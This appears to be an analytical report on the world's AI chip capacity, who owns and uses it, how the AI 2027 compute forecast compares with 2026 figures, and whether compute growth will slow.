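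The dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues captured only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Buyers had received over 9 million H100e by March 2025, according to Epoch AI's sales count, so the dataset would have covered roughly 1 to 2 million. Colossus 1, then the largest machine, had about 2 percent of the world total.

Low coverage distorts the growth rate less than it distorts the shares by country and sector, because companies tend to announce their largest machines. The dataset included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. It probably covers ordinary capacity much less well, particularly Google's, because the company rarely publicises its TPU installations.

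Pilz and colleagues found 75 percent of the performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Sales data point to a slightly lower share for Chinese owners, who had legally bought about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in another 0.3 to 1.6 million. Together, these make up 7 to 14 percent of the world total. The share of performance owned by companies rather than governments or universities rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, a large enough change that the trend would hold even with a good deal of missing data.

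### Why several doubling times can be right

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World sales of AI computing capacity | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| World sales of AI computing capacity | 2024 to 2026 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Performance of the leading supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Number of chips in a leading supercomputer | 2019 to March 2025 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
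| Capacity of the largest data centre | August 2024 to November 2026 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Operations used to train notable AI models | Since 2010 | 4.1-fold | 6 months |

World sales can grow faster than the leading machines because companies build more machines as well as larger ones. The supercomputer trend also includes the years before ChatGPT, when demand was much lower, while the record for the largest data centre covers only the recent building boom. The two nine-month figures in the table match by coincidence, since they measure different things over periods that barely overlap.

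Training can grow faster than any of the hardware because developers can also train for longer on the same machine.

Sales and the installed stock also grow at different rates when sales growth is slowing. Epoch AI estimates that new capacity grew 2.7-fold in 2025 while the stock tripled, because the stock was still small compared with that year's sales. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow towards that rate.

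### Who owns the chips

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the total, because of its TPUs.

NVIDIA says that its largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI adjusts their shares of that revenue for discounts. Hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less per server than smaller cloud companies, so they get 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the average customer. Epoch AI estimates by this method that hyperscalers own about 60 percent of the computing capacity of NVIDIA's chips. Google's and Amazon's in-house chips bring the hyperscalers' share of the world total to 71 percent.

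Among the other owners, CoreWeave had about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including chips it had not yet installed, and xAI had about 550,000. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Much of the rest probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies. Some of these run nationally backed "sovereign AI" projects outside the United States, which brought in 15 percent of NVIDIA's data centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not fully break down this group.

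CoreWeave's accounts allow an unusually direct test of these methods. The company disclosed that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI calculates 1,454 watts for an H100 from server specifications, about 1 percent less. At typical rental prices, Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's running fleet implies revenue of $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. Both checks support the conversions from power and spending used in the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, although CoreWeave is an easy case because its fleet is mostly NVIDIA chips.

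### Who uses them

The median estimates for the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) add up to about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the sum ranges from roughly 5.2 to 7.5 million.

These estimates cover only chips that the developers could use, so dividing the sum by all chips sold understates their share. A longer deployment lag reduces both the number of chips running worldwide and the estimates for OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta, which depend on the same lag. The last row of the table adjusts for both reductions.

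| World total used | World (H100e) | Five developers (H100e) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 20 million | 6.1 million | 31% |
| Chips running, with a lag of one quarter | 16 million | 6.1 million | 38% |
| Chips running, with a lag of two quarters | 12 million | 5.3 million | 44% |

All three shares are below half, which agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion. At the top of the range for the developers, 7.5 million H100e, the share in the middle row would be 47 percent. Counting the machines that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could add up to 5 more percentage points.

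Epoch AI does not fully account for the other half or more. The likely uses it lists are recommender systems, smaller developers' language models, openly available models run by companies, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics.

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent of the running chips, and their share was rising. If they quadrupled their capacity every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. If the world's capacity grew only 2.5-fold a year, their share would double in about a year and a half. Epoch AI expects that once these companies use most of the world's chips, their capacity will be able to grow only about as fast as chip production.

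### Where the count could be wrong

Prices are the largest source of error in the NVIDIA count. Most AI chips have no list price, as Epoch AI notes, and published estimates for the H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000. If the assumed price is 10 percent too high, the count is about 10 percent too low. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that 4 million Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's breakdown of NVIDIA's revenue attributes $126 billion to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would mean about 5 million chips. Epoch AI uses higher average prices, falling from about $31,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which keeps its count near Huang's.

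According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its 90 percent intervals for a single chip and quarter span a factor of about two. The world total should be more accurate because some of the errors cancel out. But an error in the price of a whole generation of NVIDIA chips would not cancel out, because it would affect every quarter in which NVIDIA sold them.

Smuggling affects the world total less than national totals. A smuggled chip first goes to a legal buyer, often a server maker or small cloud company in Asia, so NVIDIA's revenue already includes it. Epoch AI only has to reassign the chip to a different owner.

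Epoch AI leaves unsold chips out of its total until a customer takes delivery. It reports that NVIDIA held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales.

The count also never removes old chips, although they may last only three to six years. This has little effect so far. The data's chips from 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e, so removing them all would lower the total for the end of 2025 by 8 percent. If growth slows further, retirements will matter more, because old chips will make up more of the stock.

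Epoch AI's count omits some chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's in-house designs, Intel's Gaudi and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Epoch AI believes, based on fairly limited research, that these and other untracked chips make up less than 10 percent of the world's capacity. Including them would raise the total, while subtracting retired chips would lower it.

### Reliance on one research group

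Nearly every figure here for the world total, its owners and its users is based on Epoch AI's estimates, so an error in one dataset can carry over into the others. According to its changelog, besides the Trainium correction, Epoch AI found in April 2026 that its ownership data had counted Oracle's NVIDIA chips twice, inflating that dataset's total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent. Epoch AI publishes its code and corrections, so outsiders can check its work.

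Press coverage mostly repeats Epoch AI's count, so it adds little confirmation. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* (2026) quotes a July New York Times article that puts "about 20 million A.I. chips" in data centres, citing Epoch AI. That figure matches the number of H100e sold by the end of 2025, but several million of those were not yet running at that point. By July 2026 the total was certainly higher.

The most useful outside estimate of the world total comes from *Compute Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress. *Compute Forecast* models the chip supply chain and projects 100 million H100e by December 2027, ten times the March 2025 level, which implies about 10 million in March 2025. Epoch AI's January data add up to 9.6 million for the same date, or about 9.3 million after the Trainium correction. The agreement is encouraging, although 10 million is a round number and both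 groups probably relied on some of the same analysts.

The investment firm Air Street Capital's narrower count, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), covers only NVIDIA's data centre GPUs, but it lists them by owner and separates those already deployed from those still being installed or only announced. Worldwide data on which chips are deployed would remove the need to assume a deployment lag, which alone lowers the estimate of running chips from 16 million to 12 million.

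## The AI 2027 compute forecast, checked against the 2026 disclosures

Forecasts of AI progress often start from computing capacity, because the number of chips a developer has limits how large a model it can train and how many experiments it can run. One of the most detailed is the compute forecast in AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. So far the forecast has been roughly right about the number of chips in the world and at the leading developer. It was wrong about prices, which rose in 2026 instead of falling, and it probably overestimated the size of the largest training runs.

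### What the forecast projected

AI 2027 estimates the world's supply of AI chips from chip production, which is limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a chip to its memory. It projects that computing power per unit of chip area will grow 1.35-fold a year and the total area produced will grow 1.65-fold. Together these rates give growth of about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

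The leading developer's capacity grows faster than that because its share of the world's chips also rises each year. The forecast assumes for illustration that OpenAI stays in the lead and that its share rises from 5 percent at the end of 2024 to 15 to 20 percent three years later. The share grows about 1.5-fold a year, which multiplied by global growth of 2.25-fold gives 3.4-fold annual growth in OpenAI's capacity. In December 2027 the leader would have 15 to 20 million H100e and draw about 10 gigawatts (GW).

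These figures then determine how large a model the leader can train:

**Training operations = world's chips × leader's share × share used for training × peak speed × utilisation × time**

For a model in training from July 2025 to February 2026, the forecast takes a 9 percent share of 18 million H100e and assigns 40 percent of that share to training, which gives 648,000 H100e. Running for eight months at 30 percent of their dense FP16 peak, these chips would do 4 × 10^27 operations, which matches the forecast's figure. The next model, finished in March 2027, would take five times as many operations.

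### How the projections compare with later figures

The later figures below come from Epoch AI's estimates and from OpenAI's reported spending and plans. The forecast has two figures for each year's computing bill because two of its tables disagree.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20.4 million sold |
| World's AI chips, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 42 million by September, if sales kept growing at the latest rate |
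| OpenAI's average fleet, 2025 | 1 million H100e | About 0.9 million |
| OpenAI's average fleet, 2026 | 4 million H100e | 2.9 to 3.4 million |
| OpenAI's computing bill, 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| OpenAI's computing bill, 2026 | $30 billion or $40 billion | About $50 billion planned |
| Leader's power, December 2027 | About 10 GW | 10 GW or more planned |
| Largest training run by early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 operations | Probably not much larger than GPT-4.5's, from early 2025 |

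The world's chip stock is about three months ahead of the forecast. OpenAI's fleet is somewhat behind it, even though the company is spending more than forecast. The forecast's figures for 2026 imply a price of $0.86 to $1.14 per H100e-hour, but OpenAI was paying an estimated $1.60 to $1.70 at the end of 2025, and market prices have risen since. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, says short-term rental prices have risen more than 40 percent from their low in February 2026.

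The forecast of 10 GW is close to the "low-double-digit range" that OpenAI told its investors in April it would reach in 2027. OpenAI may change that plan. In November, Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that the company was discussing its capacity expectations again after the US elections. SpaceX's target of 13 GW is higher, but SpaceX rents out much of its capacity.

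It is also unclear how much computing capacity 10 GW would support. Suppose OpenAI ends 2026 with 5.5 GW and about 6 million H100e. Another 4.5 GW would add roughly 5 million H100e if it powered GB200s, or 16 million if it powered Rubins at NVIDIA's stated density. The total would be 11 to 22 million, so the forecast's 15 to 20 million is plausible if many of the new chips are Rubins.

The forecast was less accurate for individual owners. It put xAI's 2025 additions at 1.3 million H100e, based on an announcement of about $30 billion in server spending, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that xAI added at most about 400,000. Google bought 3.6 million, well above the forecast of 2.2 million. The forecast for Meta, 1.6 million, was almost exactly right.

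### How the leader divides its capacity

| Use | Forecast for 2025 | Forecast for late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 5% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 3% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 30% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

OpenAI spent about half of its computing budget on inference in 2025, more than the 30 percent in the forecast. Anthropic fits the forecast better. At most 34 percent of its computing expense in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, including free users, compared with the 28 percent the forecast gives for 2026.

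The forecast seems to have been further off on research. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, while the forecast put experiments at only 4 percent of all computing that year and training runs at 40 percent. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since a large trial run could count as either an experiment or a training run.

This helps explain why training runs fell behind the forecast although total capacity did not. OpenAI had about 1.4 million H100e midway between July 2025 and February 2026. Using 40 percent of them for eight months would have allowed a run of about 3.4 × 10^27 operations, close to the forecast. OpenAI probably had enough chips and used them for other things. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment, concludes that no leading company had done a substantially larger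 run than GPT-4.5's. It describes this conclusion as very uncertain because companies disclose so little about training.

### From capacity to capability

More computing capacity improves AI models in two main ways. A developer can train a larger model, or train it for longer. The developer can also run more experiments, which lead to algorithms that get more out of each operation. Forecasters combine the two as "effective compute", the operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

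Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a simple model. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Their model reduces to one equation:

**Growth of time horizon = *e* × (1 + *r*) × growth of computing capacity**

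Here *e* is the effect of training compute on the horizon, and *r* is the effect of experiments on algorithms. The growth rates are logarithmic, so quadrupling every year is twice as fast as doubling. The equation assumes that training and experiments each keep a constant share of research computing.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate *e* at 0.45, so ten times the training compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stayed the same. They cite an estimate of 0.95 for *r* at OpenAI. Together, these estimates imply that the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as capacity. If capacity grew fourfold a year, the horizon would grow 3.4-fold, close to the historical trend of doubling every seven months. It would grow 1.8-fold if capacity only doubled.

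To test the first part of the model, they compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of openly available models. Algorithms are nearly the same within a family, so differences in capability should come mostly from training compute. A single value of *e* explained 91 percent of the variation within the families, or 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training data. The largest models did slightly worse than the fit predicted, which could mean that returns diminish. Two families are a small sample, and the authors don't consider the result decisive.

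The same data suggest that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 each year, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 37. That range makes capability hard to predict, even for someone who knows exactly how many chips a developer has. When AI Futures Project scored AI 2027's predictions in early 2026, it found compute growth mostly on pace but overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. It likewise attributes most of its uncertainty about timing to how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

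### Why growth may slow

OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity has grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which can continue only until they use most of that stock. If the two companies kept quadrupling their capacity every year while the stock tripled, they would use about 80 percent of it within five years, according to Epoch AI. The leading company in AI 2027 would reach the limit even sooner. It has up to 20 percent of the stock at the end of 2027, and if that share then grew 1.5-fold a year, the company would need every AI chip in the world four years later.

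After that, a developer's capacity can grow only as fast as the world's, and that growth may slow. Dwarkesh breaks the current threefold yearly growth into three factors: 1.4-fold from better chips, 1.2-fold from new factories, and 1.8-fold from AI taking over production lines that used to make chips for other devices. He expects AI's share of TSMC's N3, one of the most advanced chipmaking processes, to rise from 60 to 86 percent by the end of 2027, which leaves little more to take. Without the third factor, growth falls to about 1.7-fold a year. AI 2027 forecasts almost the same rate after 2027, because it predicts that a shortage of silicon wafers will cut growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to 1.25-fold.

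Money also limits growth. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3 percent of US GDP. Once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, keeping up fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success by then. It also projects that natural text for training will run out around then.

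Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's chips adds a year of delay. A fleet growing fourfold a year takes 20 months to grow tenfold. With the extra year, that would take 32 months, and growth would fall to 2.4-fold a year. Training runs could avoid this slowdown for a year or two, because a developer can move chips from other uses to training.

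Whitfill and colleagues estimate how such a slowdown would affect capability. They use OpenAI's spending plans from September 2025, under which capacity growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, the horizon reaches one month in 2033, four years later than if the old trend continued. The delay is seven years if models must succeed 80 percent of the time, because that milestone comes later and more of the wait for it falls in the slow period. If the diminishing returns in their data are real, the delays are longer, and the one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

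OpenAI's plans have grown since then, but they still imply a slowdown. Its capacity in H100e grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. To reach 30 GW in 2030, it would have to grow 1.8-fold to 2.3-fold a year, depending on the chips. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that slowdown would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to between 12 and 16 months.

### Replies to the slowdown argument

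The most direct reply is that capability has recently grown much faster than computing. *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/year* points out that time horizons lengthened about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while computing grew only three- to fourfold a year. The post attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could expand this training quickly because it started as a very small part of their budgets. If one new method can speed up progress this much, progress depends less on chips than Whitfill and colleagues assume.

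The post still expected a return to the slower trend in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took a large share of the computing budget. In late 2026 METR said the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, which gives no sign of a slowdown. But this does not refute the longer-term argument, because the chip slowdown it predicts has not started.

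A deeper disagreement is about what limits research. In the main version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that better algorithms come only from experiments, so adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a runaway process in which AI improves its own software. When they add human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing still cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent.

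AI 2027 forecasts that most of the improvement in 2027 will come from research rather than from additional chips. The leader's capacity rises from 7 million to 12 million H100e between the first and third quarters, while AI systems doing research speed up algorithmic progress from 4 times the normal rate to 50 times. The forecast still allocates 35 percent of capacity to experiments by the end of the year, on the assumption that experiments will become the bottleneck as research labour becomes abundant.

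Evidence from 2026 doesn't settle this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same forecasters, puts progress at 70 to 90 percent of AI 2027's speed, up from 65 percent in the February assessment. The two scores aren't fully comparable because the update dropped some predictions, including those about computing in late 2025. In both assessments, one of the weakest areas was how much AI speeds up AI research, the part of the scenario that would have to overcome a shortage of chips.

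### Capacity and benchmark scores

Computing capacity does not seem to determine which company leads. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, Anthropic had 1.19 million and SpaceXAI had 615,000. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic were level in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, and Epoch AI reported a week later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

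The lead had changed before that. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists OpenAI's previous model at 166 and Anthropic's at 164. Epoch AI's November figure for the same OpenAI model was 169, so differences of two or three points mean little.

A logarithmic relationship would produce such a close result. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* models the ECI as rising by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and by about 15 points a year at the current pace. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as *METR Time Horizons Now 10x/year* estimates, then a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. OpenAI's fleet was 1.46 times the size of Anthropic's, which corresponds to only 2.5 points, or two months of progress, and a good research idea or an earlier release date can easily outweigh that. OpenAI's fleet was 2.8 times the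 size of SpaceXAI's, which corresponds to about seven points, or five months.

This agrees with the AI Futures Project, which judged in early 2026 that the leading American companies were within two months of each other, whereas AI 2027 had given its leader an advantage of three to nine months. It also fits the position of Chinese developers, who, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, have far fewer chips but were only about four months behind on the ECI in mid-2026. The update suggests that the index understates the gap.

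Much depends on what a company does with its chips. Google owns more AI computing capacity than anyone else, yet Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes its many established products as more of a hindrance than a help and treats the contest as one between OpenAI and Anthropic. This may underestimate Google, whose Gemini 4 Carbon ranked above Anthropic's models on another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, until Fable 5.2 passed it in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

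Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of who leads. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. Capacity has not predicted sales. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI had $10 billion, although OpenAI probably still had more chips. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) had described the same pattern in August.

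Capacity may matter more for serving a model than for building it. When Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April, it cited the cybersecurity risk. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that OpenAI's memo pointed investors to an analyst's suggestion that a computing shortage had also influenced the decision. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each reason counted, and OpenAI had an interest in investors believing the shortage explanation.

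The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling quickly, which also reduces the value of a large fleet. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that it has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, a company with two-thirds of a rival's budget can afford the same result less than two months later. The decline applies to running models, not training them, and it helps followers more than leaders because the newest capabilities are still expensive.

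### Publishing capacity as a competitive move

Most of the capacity figures that companies publish or leak are meant for investors. OpenAI sent its gigawatt comparison to investors in the week that Anthropic announced Mythos, and SpaceX reports its capacity to shareholders. Meta's promise of more computing per researcher than any rival was meant for people it wanted to hire. Chip makers and power companies have to expand years ahead of demand, so a large capacity target can also persuade them to reserve supplies for a customer.

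SpaceX's target of 13 GW shows what a company can gain from a large capacity target. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months* reports that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis called the target achievable after identifying more than 9 GW of possible capacity at SpaceX's sites, 3.6 GW of it under construction. SpaceX's shares rose nearly 4 percent that Tuesday, but they had also risen the day before, so the analysis may not have been the cause. SemiAnalysis had earlier estimated that 10 GW of capacity could bring in $300 billion a year if SpaceX rented out half of what it added.

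Large targets can also damage a company's credibility. Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, noted that OpenAI then planned to spend $600 billion by 2030, less than half what it had originally promised. OpenAI also paused its British Stargate project in the week of the memo because of energy costs and regulation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*.

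There is some evidence that published figures speed up building. In the weeks around OpenAI's memo, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt deals with Google and Amazon and then rented Colossus 1. SpaceX raised its target from 10 to 13 GW two months after sceptics had questioned the lower figure. OpenAI had increased its budget by July. Each of these moves could plausibly be a response to a rival's numbers.

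They also have simpler explanations. Anthropic's annualised revenue had more than tripled in one quarter and its service kept failing under the load, so it needed more chips regardless of what OpenAI published. The deal with Google came before the memo. Google has never disclosed its total capacity, yet it has the largest fleet and more than doubled its capital spending in a year. On balance, demand seems to drive construction far more than published figures do.

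Physical limits can also keep a company from meeting its target. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute than Google's entire lifetime* describes 89 gas turbines at Colossus 2 with a combined capacity of about 2.5 GW, but emissions rules will eventually let SpaceX use only about half of that capacity. Even with a planned 1.2 GW from the grid, the site would be about 300 MW short. SpaceX starts some buildings before it has decided how to power them, which saves time but could leave chips idle for lack of electricity.

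Disclosure could also help companies slow down together. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time, called on other developers to do the same, and proposed using the measure to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Unlike gigawatts, it reflects what a developer has achieved with its chips, including any gains from better algorithms. But it also depends on the test text and how a model splits that text into tokens, so developers would have to agree on a common test to compare results.
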